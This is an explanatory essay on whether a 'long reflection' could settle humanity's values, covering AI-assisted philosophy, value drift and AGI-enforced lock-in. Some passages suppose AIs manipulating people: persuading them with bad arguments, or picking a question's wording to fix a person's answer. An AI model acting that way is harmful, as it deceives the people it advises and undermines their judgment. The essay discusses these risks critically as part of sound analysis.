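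Bentham's Bulldog describes a training plan called the escalating ladder. Since it is easier to recognise good philosophy than to write it, human philosophers could assess AIs slightly better than themselves, those AIs could assess a still better generation, and so on. Moorhouse is sceptical that this would work well enough, according to the summary of a Forethought podcast. The summary also mentions the danger that people will select against conclusions that seem weird to them and lock in something mediocre. If the moral truth is alien to us, human assessors might reject the AI that finds it.

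The researcher Carl Shulman proposes another plan, in which developers would build several superintelligent AIs with different habits of reasoning, some giving more weight to intuitions and others to simplicity. They would test the AIs on questions with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and forecasting, and then consult the best performers about ethics. Carlsmith had discussed a similar idea in 2021 and asked why habits that work on checkable questions should also work in ethics. Physicists may do well to prefer simple theories because the physical world is often simple, but that gives an anti-realist no reason to prefer simple values.

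Current models are already fairly good at some parts of philosophy. Professional philosophers have written guides to what a good analysis of various moral dilemmas should consider. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) found that guides written by leading models covered 83–89% of the considerations in the philosophers' guides. This is good evidence that models can identify what is relevant to a dilemma, but weaker evidence that they can weigh those considerations correctly, which is where philosophers themselves disagree.

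Models are also getting better at judging arguments. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) reports that newer and larger models generally do better, with GPT-5 ahead of GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 ahead of Claude Opus 3. Training models to please users or avoid controversy could have made them worse philosophers instead. Bentham's Bulldog ranks current models above most undergraduates but below PhD students. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill discussed how "absurdly useful" ChatGPT is for analytic philosophy.

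Wei Dai doubts that anyone knows how to tell whether an AI is truly competent at philosophy. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), he compared the problem to image generators, which at the time often drew hands with six fingers. Developers could tell whether they were making progress because anyone can see a sixth finger, but flaws in a philosophical argument are much harder to see, and good examples to train on are scarce.

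A commenter replied that people would notice if AIs were bad at philosophy and would refuse to hand power to them, just as they would not employ an AI mathematician that was bad at maths. Dai answered that AIs might become so persuasive that people could not defend themselves against bad arguments. He also thought people could probably recover from a bad economic policy, whereas they might lock in bad values permanently.

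Even honest AIs would face an enormous task. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai likened philosophy to an endless debate, and he has since described it as a tree of arguments and counterarguments that grows exponentially. If every argument has three replies, the twentieth round contains about 3.5 billion arguments. Someone who read one a minute without sleeping would need 6,600 years to finish that round. A computer a million times faster would need less than three days, but it would need 23 million years for the fortieth. Even a very fast reader would therefore have to know which arguments to pursue, and philosophers who have read the same literature often disagree about that.

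Dai warns that AI could even slow philosophy down, if it becomes better at making bad ideas sound plausible than at finding good ones. It might also give different answers to different people. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) quotes a related warning, that agreeing with a text as you read it is very different from producing one. Writers have to search for the right word, but they easily accept an approximate one when reading an AI's draft.

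Asking people what they think may not be a safe way to check whether longer reflection gives better answers. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Carlsmith imagines an AI that can predict how a person would answer each wording of a question, so that it chooses her answer by choosing the wording. He expects advanced AIs to be capable of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection, but he worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it.

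Dai thinks the solution requires a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how to do philosophy. It would have to explain the right way to reflect on values, so convincingly that everyone came to accept it. He is uncertain how fast AI will advance in the subject, and has acknowledged that philosophy might speed up more than science because it does not have to wait for experimental results.

### Philosophy in a vacuum

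Stocker thinks that when MacAskill cites Aristotle's defence of slavery, he assumes that a philosopher's circumstances can only make his work worse. The Greek historian Thucydides hoped his account of the Peloponnesian War would be "a possession for all time", but he could not have written it without living through the war. If philosophers' circumstances also explain what is best in their work, ten thousand years of calm might produce little of lasting value.

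People in a long reflection would also have their own society to defend. Stocker imagines one that reached the long reflection by creating and destroying trillions of conscious AIs. Its philosophers might be as reluctant to admit that those AIs had mattered as Aristotle was to condemn slavery.

Other critics fear that people in a sheltered society would forget how to reason. Engineers learn to heed evidence because their bridges collapse if they don't, and this habit may help them think about ethics too. If the reflection also ended economic growth, people could get richer mainly at one another's expense, which would give them a strong incentive to use moral arguments for their own gain. Someone who grew up without poverty or factory farms might never feel the urgency that leads some people to devote their lives to helping others.

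However, practical success is a poor guide to morality. Slave traders, for example, understood their business well and made a lot of money. Contact with reality corrects beliefs about what works, but it corrects moral beliefs only where they depend on what works.

The critics are still right that reflection could make people's answers worse. The earlier example of the crowded and sparse plans assumed that reflection either finds the truth or leaves everyone's beliefs unchanged. Suppose instead that it has a 50% chance of finding the truth and a 20% chance of convincing everyone of the wrong view. A safe wait is then worth

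0.5 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 60 = 68,

compared with 80 before. If the chance of convincing everyone of the wrong view rises to 35%, the wait is worth 59, and the civilisation would do better to choose immediately and get 60.

But Ord would postpone only irreversible choices, so people could still gain practical experience by doing science, running businesses and trying new ways of living. MacAskill has suggested encouraging a variety of societies with fairly free migration between them, so that people can learn from where others choose to live. For example, a town could share all its property for twenty years and give up the experiment if everyone was miserable.

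Experiments like this would mostly show what makes life better for the people who take part. They would show much less about population ethics, because people who were never born cannot move to a society that would have created them. Migration could also be a misleading measure, because a pleasant society whose members had almost no children might attract the most people even though it would die out without immigrants raised elsewhere. An experiment that created digital minds might be impossible to reverse, because the experimenters could end it only by deleting those minds.

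## Whether values would drift during the wait

Suppose a society begins its long reflection with strict laws to protect privacy and animals. A thousand years later it has repealed them all, and hardly anyone minds. The fifth premise is that values do not drift during the wait, so it matters whether this society had good reasons to change its mind.

A civilisation that repeals its protections for privacy and animals after a long reflection may have good reasons. If blackmail and persecution had disappeared, people might have stopped wanting privacy because they no longer needed it, without any change in their deeper values. They might also have found a mistake in the arguments for protecting animals. But perhaps the last farm closed early in the reflection, most people never met an animal after that, and their concern for animals faded because they rarely had occasion to feel it. That would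 be value drift, even though it led to the same repeal.

### Three tests for telling learning from drift

One test is whether the earlier society would approve of the change. Brian Tomasik's essay *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* uses a similar test. It defines goal preservation as preventing a civilisation's goals from drifting, except perhaps where the change would be approved under its current goals.

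Earlier societies would have rejected many changes that now look like progress. Tomasik suggests that medieval peasants might be horrified by modern gender equality and lack of religion. A reader of Hanson's *Abstraction Worsens Drift* asks whether we would be better off if our culture had frozen in 1500. The test can also be too lenient, because a society might approve in advance of whatever its descendants conclude after an open debate, and the most persuasive speakers might win that debate with bad arguments.

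Asking the later society whether it approves of how its values changed is not much use either, because almost any change would pass that test. People who don't care about animals rarely regret not caring. The test does catch changes that people wish they could undo, such as an addiction, so a failure is more informative than a pass.

A better test for drift is to check whether each step from the old view to the new one was sound. If people had stopped protecting animals, for example, historians could look for the argument that persuaded them and check it. If they found only that people had mentioned animals less and less, they would have good reason to suspect drift.

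But small errors add up. If a society reaches its new view in 100 steps, and each has an independent 99% chance of being sound, the chance that all of them are sound is about 37%. Many values also never rested on arguments. If a woman cares about animals because she grew up with a dog, and her descendant doesn't care because she grew up without one, historians have no argument to check. The historians also belong to the later society, so their idea of a good argument may have drifted too.

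### Bad copies and catchy ideas

Each generation has to learn its values from earlier ones. With 25 years to a generation, a 10,000-year reflection lasts 400 generations. If each generation kept 99% of what its parents cared about and nobody recovered the rest, 67% of the original values would survive after 1,000 years and about 2% after 10,000. If people lived longer and a generation lasted 1,000 years, about 90% would survive the whole reflection, although people's values might change a great deal within such long lives.

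Abstract values are especially hard to copy. A child can learn a ritual by watching it, but she has to work out what fairness means from how people behave, and her brother may reach a different conclusion. *Abstraction Worsens Drift* notes that such errors may cancel out when many people learn from many different examples. If someone averages what she learns from 100 independent role models, her typical error is a tenth of what it would be with one. But if everyone learns from the same few films and heroes, they all make the same mistake. A society that reflects for centuries would probably end up with very abstract values, so these errors are a serious problem for it.

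Ideas can also spread because they are memorable or flattering, or because recruiting others is part of the belief. Suppose 1% of people hold such a view, and the ratio of believers to non-believers grows by 1% a year. After about 920 years, 99% of people will believe it, even if nobody ever had a good argument for it. Good arguments can spread in the same way, but for them to prevail, a society would need to reward accuracy strongly enough to outweigh every other reason an idea might catch on.

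### When growth beats other aims

Competition can change a society's values without changing anyone's mind, because people with certain values gain power while people with different values lose it. In *Can goodness compete?*, a talk from July 2025, Carlsmith asks whether good values would survive such competition even if AIs did all the work and served their owners faithfully.

One reason for hope is the "strategy-stealing assumption", named by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. On this assumption, someone with good values can copy whatever her ruthless rivals do to gain resources, and behave differently only when she uses them. Someone who wants to create happy people can gather resources in the same way as a rival who wants to make paperclips.

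Carlsmith thinks this could fail against what he calls locusts, agents that only want to grow and consume as fast as possible. A locust might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Someone who wanted to use the galaxy for anything else, even paperclips, would fall behind. They could not bargain with the locust to avoid the waste, because the locust likes burning galaxies.

Less extreme differences matter too. People who refuse to lie or who protect the weak may lose to people without those scruples. Worrying about value drift is also a disadvantage, since a group that doesn't care what its descendants want can put the resources needed to control their values to other uses. And people who reflect less may act faster. Small advantages compound over a long wait. If two groups start at the same size and one gains 0.1% a year on the other, it will be almost three times as large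 as the other after 1,000 years and about 22,000 times as large after 10,000.

How much this would matter in space depends on whether defence is easier than attack. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thinks there is about an 80% chance that defence is easier, and concludes that leaving locusts alone would lose about 20% of the value of the future. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about space warfare. He also allows that a locust world might have some value, since locusts would have to be very intelligent to build spaceships and so might be conscious. But he thinks the best futures probably require limits on this kind of competition.

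Competition can also distort reflection. Tan (2026) argues in *The sterile society* that competitors come to pursue measurable stand-ins for their goals, and that this gradually removes the variety people need to adapt. For example, a society that promoted philosophers according to how many people they persuaded would end up with philosophers who were persuasive but not necessarily right.

### Getting used to waiting

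People sometimes come to value for its own sake something they first wanted only as a means. Carlsmith mentions this as a way for values to shift towards power and growth, but people could also come to value waiting in this way. For hundreds of generations, parents would teach their children that nothing is worse than an irreversible mistake. The institutions that ran the reflection would employ people who had good reason to prolong it. Adventurous people might lose influence or give up.

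By the end of the wait, most people might prefer an empty universe to a full one, either because they had learned through reflection that empty galaxies are better or because they had just grown used to them. Nobody has tried a pause like this, so it's impossible to say how strong the effect would be.

### Hanson's case that culture is already drifting

Robin Hanson thinks humanity has already damaged the process that used to keep its cultures healthy. In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he starts from the idea that cultures evolve by natural selection. People copy habits from one another, and groups whose habits help them survive tend to grow and spread.

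Some habits can vary within a culture. One firm can try new software, and others can copy it if it works. But people punish those who break certain norms, so an entire society has to change them together. Payment for organs is legal only in Iran, for example, so people elsewhere can't try it on their own. Such norms can evolve only through competition between whole cultures.

Hanson argues that this process worked well in 1700, when the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, each with perhaps a thousand people. If one adopted a harmful marriage custom, it might starve or its neighbours might absorb it. The world economy took about a thousand years to double, so cultures had plenty of time to adapt, and most people were trying not to change anything.

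Since then, governments have merged these peasants into one or two hundred nations, whose elites share much the same culture. Wealth, medicine and peace mean that cultures rarely die. The world economy doubles about every 20 years, and people admire activists who transform moral norms. Harmful norms therefore appear more often and last longer, so they accumulate.

Hanson uses "harmful" to mean maladaptive, or bad for a culture's survival and growth. His main evidence is falling fertility. In *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift*, he dates the peak in annual births to 2016 and expects the world's population to start shrinking in about 30 years. The UN expects the population to peak later, around 2080, according to *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay by his interviewer. But IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) quotes an assessment that birth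 rates are probably already too low, for the first time in history, to keep the population steady in the long run.

There are simpler explanations for this decline. In *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, Fernández-Villaverde (2026) presents research with Patrick Norrick that attributes it to modern life, which makes it easier to have no children and harder to have a third. Hanson's own *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?* lists similar causes, such as contraception and pensions, which let people follow old habits without having many children. He thinks weak selection explains why cultures have not corrected the problem.

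He asked five language models how much slower correction has become, and their middle answer was a factor of about 5.5. A mistake that once lasted 50 years would now last 275. If a new harmful norm appeared every century, a society would have an average of 2.75 of them at any time, compared with 0.5 before. But the factor is only a guess by language models, and a single trend in birth rates can't show that norms in general are getting worse.

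Hanson expects fast-growing religious groups to replace today's dominant culture, as Christianity replaced paganism in Rome. The Amish number about 400,000 and double every 20 years. At that rate they would reach 8 billion in about 285 years. Commenters on *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* doubt the Amish would stay the same that long, and one suggests that liberal groups would split off and form a new majority. Hanson himself expects the Amish to grow rich and drift too. If each cycle took 500 years, a 10,000-year reflection would span 20 civilisations.

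Hanson also expects innovation to stop as the population falls. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* is more sceptical of this, partly because universities and other specialised institutions may matter more for innovation than the number of people. Hanson concedes that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going, but he doubts it will arrive within the next 50 to 100 years. Recent progress in AI makes such a long wait seem unlikely.

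### Adaptive is not the same as good

If the Amish replace a culture that has too few children, natural selection is working as it should. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* therefore asks from whose point of view the change would be bad. Hanson replied that people value parts of their culture that would disappear, and that Romans who loved their culture should likewise have wanted to save it. He most wants to preserve open intellectual inquiry.

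This is a reasonable concern, but adaptive values can still be bad. Many of the cultures that survived the harsh competition before 1700 kept slaves.

Hanson's argument still matters for the long reflection because a society has to survive to finish it. He writes that "only adaptive cultures last", so if open inquiry makes a culture less likely to survive, the reflection could die out along with the people who believed in it. A long reflection would also need peace, wealth and worldwide discussion, the same conditions he blames for weakening selection.

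In *Cultural Scope* (November 2026), he describes a change in the other direction. Fewer of our habits now depend on culture at the largest scale, since people can vary their technology and business practices freely. This probably makes drift less severe, because a global culture can go wrong in fewer ways. A reflecting society could extend this freedom to more areas of life, but it would still need to make some decisions together, including what to do with the galaxies.

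### When everyone asks the same adviser

AI could reduce variety further if billions of people asked the same few models for advice. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies how this might entrench false beliefs. Language models learn opinions from people and repeat them to others, who may treat the repetition as independent evidence. The next model then learns from those people, and the cycle continues.

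Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 people, who are all trying to estimate the same number. Each person keeps making measurements of her own, with some random error. She also consults the AI, which bases its opinion on everyone's stated beliefs, including hers. She doesn't realise this, so she counts her own evidence twice. If the AI gives each person's belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂, the group is certain to settle on a wrong answer when

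(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

A weight of 1 means trusting someone else's belief as much as one's own. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. Everyone eventually finds the truth if the weights stay below it. Above it, the echoes grow exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so the evidence can never outweigh them, and thinking for longer makes people more confident but no more accurate. The threshold may be harder to reach in a large society, because people tend to trust each individual less when there are more people to listen to.

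Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a small language model played 100 people with different opinions on four controversial topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations. Over 200 rounds, the simulated people consulted an authority that summarised their views back to them. On every topic, their opinions gathered near one end of the scale. But the simulation included no new evidence that might have corrected them, and the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority.

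Finally, the researchers examined about 838,000 real conversations between 167,000 people and two families of models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, over one year. They measured the variety of concepts in people's messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety in these areas fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of three model updates. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, updates appeared to reduce variety on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

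Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and don't know why variety fell after the updates. People may have learned which subjects the models handled best, for instance. The concepts people mention to a chatbot are also a poor measure of what they believe, and a single year of data is almost no evidence about what would happen over centuries. The mathematical model is more useful because it shows how a society could become permanently mistaken even if everyone in it were gathering good evidence.

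### Whose values should count?

Some people may not mind if values drift. We don't let the people of 1500 veto our laws, so it may seem arrogant to want a veto over the people of 3500. Tomasik adds that we should expect values to change enormously. He imagines a small mammal 50 million years ago that notices tails have been getting longer and predicts that they will keep growing. The trend towards compassion over the last few centuries may be just as temporary. It would be surprising if, of all the creatures that have ever lived, 21st-century humans were the ones whose values lasted.

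But a likely change can still be unwelcome. Tomasik quotes the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist alters it to enjoy burning them. The altered agent will be content, but the original has every reason to prevent the change. The founders of a long reflection would be in a similar position. They would accept delay and danger in the hope of better answers, and drift could leave the decision to people whose values arose by accident.

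How bad value drift would be depends on what is valuable. On an easygoing moral view, people with accidental values might still choose well, but on a fussy view they would probably lose almost everything of value. In the earlier example, a 10,000-year wait made sense only if the annual hazard, including the danger of corrupted values, stayed below about 1 in 35,000. That is roughly 1 in 1,400 per generation, and no society has shown that its values are that stable.

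Later people have a strong claim to run their own lives as they like, but a weaker claim to decide the fate of billions of galaxies, because that choice would affect countless people who don't yet exist. Their right to choose also doesn't make them likely to choose well.

Settling space early would not prevent values from drifting. Ord warns that the values of distant settlements could change so much that we might be tempted to say new civilisations had replaced the original one. He thinks it is unclear whether this would generally be for better or worse. Neighbouring groups of galaxies could exchange hundreds of messages before the expansion of space separated them permanently, but anyone who sent a question to Andromeda would wait about 5 million years for an answer.

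People who stayed on Earth could argue with one another every day, so they would be much more likely to notice their mistakes than people in scattered settlements. But if their values all drifted the same way, the mistake would affect every galaxy they later settled. Scattered settlements would probably drift in different directions, and some might find good values even if most did not.

### Can a civilisation keep its goals?

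People who care about their goals have a strong incentive to preserve them, and future technology might make this easier. Digital minds could make exact copies of themselves or return to an earlier state, which humans can't do. Tomasik discusses Christiano's suggestion that machines could adopt their owners' values more faithfully than children adopt their parents'. If owners also kept their share of the world's wealth, the overall mix of values might change much less than it does now.

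Tomasik doubts that the distribution of wealth would stay fixed, because some investments do much better than others, and wars and revolutions move wealth around. He thinks a deeper difficulty is that a society's goals emerge from complicated interactions among millions of people and institutions. They aren't stored in any single place, so there may be nothing definite to protect. The values of digital minds might even drift faster than those of humans, since a program is easier to edit than a brain.

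Self-improvement adds to the danger. An AI that rewrites itself a billion times will almost certainly change its goals, even if each rewrite has only a one-in-a-million chance of altering them. It could try to prove that each new version has the same goals, but Tomasik thinks this would be extremely difficult. A proof would also need an exact statement of the goals, which a society still in a long reflection does not have.

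Tomasik leans towards thinking that preserving goals over the long term is hard, though he is unsure. Even if a civilisation eventually manages it, he thinks its values may already have drifted so far that they would seem alien to us.

### Stopping drift without stopping thought

A society could try to slow drift by restricting what people may change. Hanson's advice in *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift* is to "change hows, not whys", which means experimenting freely with methods while being conservative about basic goals. This might suit a society that already had the right goals, but a society in a long reflection is still trying to find out which goals are right, so it can't treat them as settled.

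He also proposes letting speculative markets guide groups by estimating how likely they are to thrive. Traders could eventually settle a bet on whether a group will still exist in 200 years, but never one on whether totalism is true.

Someone would have to enforce stronger measures. The psychologist B. F. Skinner accepted that designing a culture means controlling how people behave. He saw that institutions would have to restrain the controllers, but Hanson argues in *Skinner, Stewart, Wilson on Deliberate Culture* that Skinner had no idea how to build them. Carlsmith similarly worries that authorities trying to limit competition might have to restrict growth, reproduction and new technology, and could end up preventing people from exploring and learning.

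Nobody can reliably tell good changes in values from bad ones in advance. Suppose 10 good changes and 40 bad ones would occur during a period of reflection if nobody interfered. A strict rule, such as requiring a large majority for several generations, might block 95% of the bad changes and 60% of the good ones. The society would then adopt only two bad changes, but it would also adopt only four of the ten good ones. Blocking every change would prevent all drift, but it would also make the wait pointless.

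Digital minds might offer a way to check for drift without preventing change. A society could store copies of people from the first year of the reflection, wake them a thousand years later and ask what they thought of the new laws on privacy and animals. If they had to answer at once, they might be shocked for reasons as poor as a medieval peasant's would be today. They could first spend decades studying the arguments and living among the people who believed them, but then their values might drift as well.

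## Events that could fix the future before reflection ends

Waking copies of people from the past for advice could help a society notice that its values were drifting. The same technology would be just as useful to a ruler who wanted to stop its values from changing at all, because he could put copies of himself permanently in charge of the courts and the army.

The sixth premise is that no event settles the large choices before people finish reflecting on them. MacAskill hopes for something like a long reflection, but he has also given some of the strongest reasons to doubt this premise. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he argues that events within our lifetimes could settle much of how the long-run future goes.

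### What counts as lock-in

The best definition of lock-in MacAskill knows comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans across nearly all intellectual work.) They say an event locks in some feature of the world if it was notably uncertain beforehand how that feature would turn out in the long run, and far fewer outcomes have a real chance afterwards. In a "global value lock-in", the feature is the values of everyone with power. Before the event, these people might have ended up with many different values, but afterwards they are very unlikely ever to adopt any outside a much smaller set.

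Suppose ten religions each have a 10% chance of dominating the long-run future. A war leaves two of them with a 49% chance each, while the other eight share the remaining 2%. Those two may go on fighting for centuries, but the war has already locked in much of the outcome by nearly eliminating the other eight's chances.

Other definitions require something to stay the same. *What is lock-in* compares several proposals, including one on which a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. MacAskill thinks such definitions are hard to get right. A strict standard for what counts as staying the same leaves out a society that can never stop swinging between boom and bust, while a loose one includes cases that nobody would call lock-in.

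He also dislikes the term because it suggests a trap nobody can escape, while the cases that worry him most include rulers who could change course at any time but never do. He prefers "persistent path dependence". An event has this kind of effect if it could easily have gone otherwise and its consequences both last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's remaining life and predictably change how good the future is. For example, whether the United States or China dominated the world after superintelligence arrived might matter for billions of years, even if the winner's government later changed beyond recognition.

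When judging a long reflection, it is more useful to ask whether a ruler will listen to the philosophers than whether he can. If he never listens, their work is wasted whether or not he was free to do so.

### A constitution that enforces itself

Suppose a country, company or alliance dominates the world and wants its constitution to last forever. According to the Forethought essay's account of the argument in *AGI and Lock-in*, such a power could train an AGI to understand the constitution and want to enforce it. It could then let this AGI govern, or build every police and military robot to obey the constitution and consult the AGI when the text was unclear. It would store copies of the AGI in many places so that no single disaster could destroy them all. Because the AGIs doing the daily work might change as they learned, the power would reload the original from time to time to check on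 them.

Human institutions can't consult their dead founders. American judges argue about what James Madison and Alexander Hamilton would have thought of a law, and MacAskill compares having the stored AGI to being able to summon their ghosts and ask. Constitutions have usually changed because their drafters died and later generations read them differently. An AGI that never died or forgot what the drafters meant would remove this cause of change.

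Stored copies can last because of error correction. A computer stores the same information several times, compares the copies and repairs any that differ from the majority. Suppose each copy has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of damage each year and the computer checks them annually. The information is then lost only if most copies are damaged in the same year.

| Number of copies | Chance of losing the original within 10,000 years | Chance within a billion years |
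|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | practically certain |
| 3 | 3% | practically certain |
| 5 | 0.01% | over 99.9% |
| 7 | 0.00004% | 3% |
| 9 | about 1 in 800 million | 0.01% |

A file that would hardly last through the period of reflection could therefore outlast the Earth if a few copies were added. By the previous section's arithmetic, an AI that rewrote itself a billion times would almost certainly end up with different goals. But it could compare each new version with an original that had never been rewritten.

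The table assumes that the copies fail independently. But a flaw in the original will be in every copy, and an enemy who can corrupt one may be able to corrupt them all. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes sending an AI police officer with every spacecraft, which raises the same problem. One bug could ruin every colony if the officers are identical, but using different designs increases the chance that at least one is faulty.

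Error correction also preserves only what somebody has managed to store. A ruler can keep a text or a mind intact for a billion years, but a whole culture is spread across millions of people and has no original copy to restore. This limit may do little to help people governed by a preserved text.

A group could do this without ruling the world. A single country could set up such an institution at home, which would matter in the long run if the country later became dominant or kept a stable share of power. Two countries could also sign a treaty and have AIs enforce it, if each could inspect the other's AIs well enough to know what they would do. Some of these treaties would be welcome because they could prevent wars.

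### Rulers who never die and citizens who never object

Death has always limited how long one person's values can dominate. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or training an AGI to imitate him closely. Stalin could then have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine that stopped ageing would have a similar effect, except that it would not produce copies.

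Even rulers who die could pass on their values if they could design the next generation. Children today pick up their parents' values imperfectly and often reject them. Most future minds will probably be digital, and their makers will be able to choose what those minds want. Parents may one day be able to do the same for biological children. A dictator with this power could create citizens who sincerely loved him, so he would have little need for secret police.

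Designed minds could also freeze the values of a free society. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances when old scientists die and younger ones, who grew up with the new ideas, replace them. If moral progress works the same way, it depends on children being free to disagree with their parents. Parents who designed every child's mind to hold the best morality of their time would end that process, even if they acted out of love. Parents who did this in 1800 might have passed on a calm acceptance of slavery.

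People might also make their own values permanent. Today we can change our beliefs and desires only clumsily, for instance by choosing different friends or taking up meditation. If we understood the brain, or the code of a digital mind, well enough, we could choose our beliefs exactly. A religious zealot could make himself so certain of his faith that no evidence would ever change his mind. Respectable people might do something similar under social pressure, to prove that they could never adopt a view their neighbours found repulsive.

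Smaller changes could have the same result. Someone might change her own desires so that she wants to obey her teacher and wants to keep wanting to. She could still undo the change, but she would no longer have a reason to. A long reflection depends on people being open to persuasion, and she would not be. If a tenth of the people with power did this in the first year, they would still be voting the same way in year ten thousand.

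### A world without surprises

Rulers have often lost power because of events they did not foresee. Printing, gunpowder and the steam engine all upset existing governments. MacAskill expects such shocks to become rarer as civilisation approaches technological maturity, when it has invented nearly everything it ever will. Better forecasting would also help rulers avoid mistakes, and better technology would protect them from floods, droughts and epidemics.

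Competition is another cause of change, and a global concentration of power would weaken it. The extreme case is a dictator, but a world government or one dominant country would also have no foreign rivals to copy or fear. A dictator would never have to defend his views against anyone who disagreed, though he might later give up power or think hard about his values, so his victory would not settle everything at once. MacAskill adds that people who fight their way to absolute power are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic.

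A regime that wanted to last would have to remove most of these dangers together. Suppose six independent dangers, such as rebellion, invasion and new technology, each have a 0.5% chance of ending it in any year. It will last about 33 years on average. If it eliminates five of them, the average rises to only 200 years, because the sixth remains. To have a good chance of lasting 10,000 years, it would need to bring the total risk below about 1 in 15,000 a year. Technological maturity or immortality alone would therefore not be enough. The worry is that AGI could provide most of the mechanisms for removing these dangers within a few years or decades of one another.

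### The first claims on the stars

The future could be fixed without any single group winning, if every group could hold what it had. Military strategists call a situation defence-dominant when it is much easier to protect territory than to take it. On Earth this has never lasted, because attackers always found a way to breach castles or cross trenches. It might last between stars, because an attacker would have to cross light years of space to reach a defender who could draw on a whole star's energy.

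The first division of the star systems could be nearly permanent. If each system belonged to whoever reached it first, they would go to whoever was most powerful when the first ships left. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. A fairer method might avoid both results but could still rest on a moral mistake. Owners could trade or give away their systems later, but the resulting distribution would still depend heavily on the first one.

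Launching the first ships could take surprisingly few resources. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) works out what it would take to send probes to every galaxy within reach. Each probe would carry a replicator, a machine that lands on an asteroid or planet and builds more machines from the material there. Acorns do something similar with soil and sunlight, and Armstrong and Sandberg guess that a replicator might weigh as little as 30 grams. A much more conservative design from 1980 weighed 500 tons.

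Most of the probe's mass would be the rocket that slows it on arrival. A swarm of solar collectors capturing a third of the sun's output would power launchers near the sun, which would give the probe its initial speed.

| How the probe slows down | Probe mass | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies targeted | Launch time, 30-gram replicator | Launch time, 500-ton replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
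| Nuclear fission | 35 tons | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 15 tons | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| No rocket | 1 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The launch times include spare probes, since a speck of dust can destroy a probe at these speeds. Reaching each galaxy takes 40 of the fastest probes. The probes without rockets would rely on the expansion of space to slow them, which works only for very distant targets.

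The energy needed is small only compared with the sun's output. At humanity's present rate of energy use, launching a single fusion probe would take about three years' supply, and launching all of them would take over 4 billion years' worth. So the solar collectors have to be built first. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest taking Mercury apart to make them. A square kilometre of solar panels would power the first mining, and the mined material would become more panels, which would power more mining. The planet would be gone in about 31 years, with most of the work done in the last four.

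A process that grows like this gives an advantage to whoever starts first. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a forum post on space governance, estimates that a rival who began four years late would need about 80 times the initial investment to catch up. The post describes three successive stages at which one group might take control of the future, by dominating the Earth, the sun's energy or the galaxy. Commenters were sceptical. One compared today's space technology to a medieval blacksmith's shop and the proposed mining operation to a modern battery factory. Another thought that growth on Earth would probably decide the contest before anyone needed to leave.

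Distance also weakens a first claim. Suppose someone breaks the pause and sends a probe to Andromeda at 99% of light speed. It will take about 25,000 years longer than light does. Everyone else could reflect for another 10,000 years, send a probe at 99.99% of light speed, and still arrive some 15,000 years earlier. But if the target were a star 100 light years away, a head start of little more than a year would be enough for the slower probe to arrive first. First claims are therefore most dangerous close to home, unless the people who make them can already travel almost as fast as physics allows.

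The AI police officers in the Forethought proposal are meant to stop colonies from seizing their neighbours' stars, destroying the universe or creating vast amounts of suffering. According to the proposal, launching them would itself be a lock-in event, because they would enforce one set of rules everywhere. Using them might mean delaying the first probes until people had thought carefully about those rules.

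### Ten years that buy twenty

A government does not need a plan for the next million years to stay in power that long. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which each period of security gives rulers the time to secure a longer one. Suppose the leaders of a world government are very likely to hold power for 10 years. In that time they arrange to hold it for another 20, and during those 20 they arrange for another 40. After n periods they have ruled for

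10 × (2ⁿ − 1) years.

Ten periods come to 10,230 years, slightly more than the whole of a 10,000-year reflection.

Whether they get that far depends on how the risk changes. If each period carries a 5% chance of losing power, they have a 60% chance of getting through ten, and if the periods continue they will eventually fall. If the risk starts at 5% and halves each time, the chance of never losing power is

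0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.90.

Ord relied on the same arithmetic when he asked humanity to keep reducing its risk of catastrophe. A tyranny that kept reducing its own risk of collapse would benefit just as much.

Control can also widen over time. A group might begin by securing only its own position and start to fix particular laws much later. The decisive moment could therefore come before any of the technologies exist. MacAskill thinks the founding of the United States in the 18th century may have been such a moment. The founders' liberal values have survived in recognisable form for about 250 years. If the country reaches superintelligence first, and AGIs then enforce institutions based on those values, the founders will have influenced the very long-term future.

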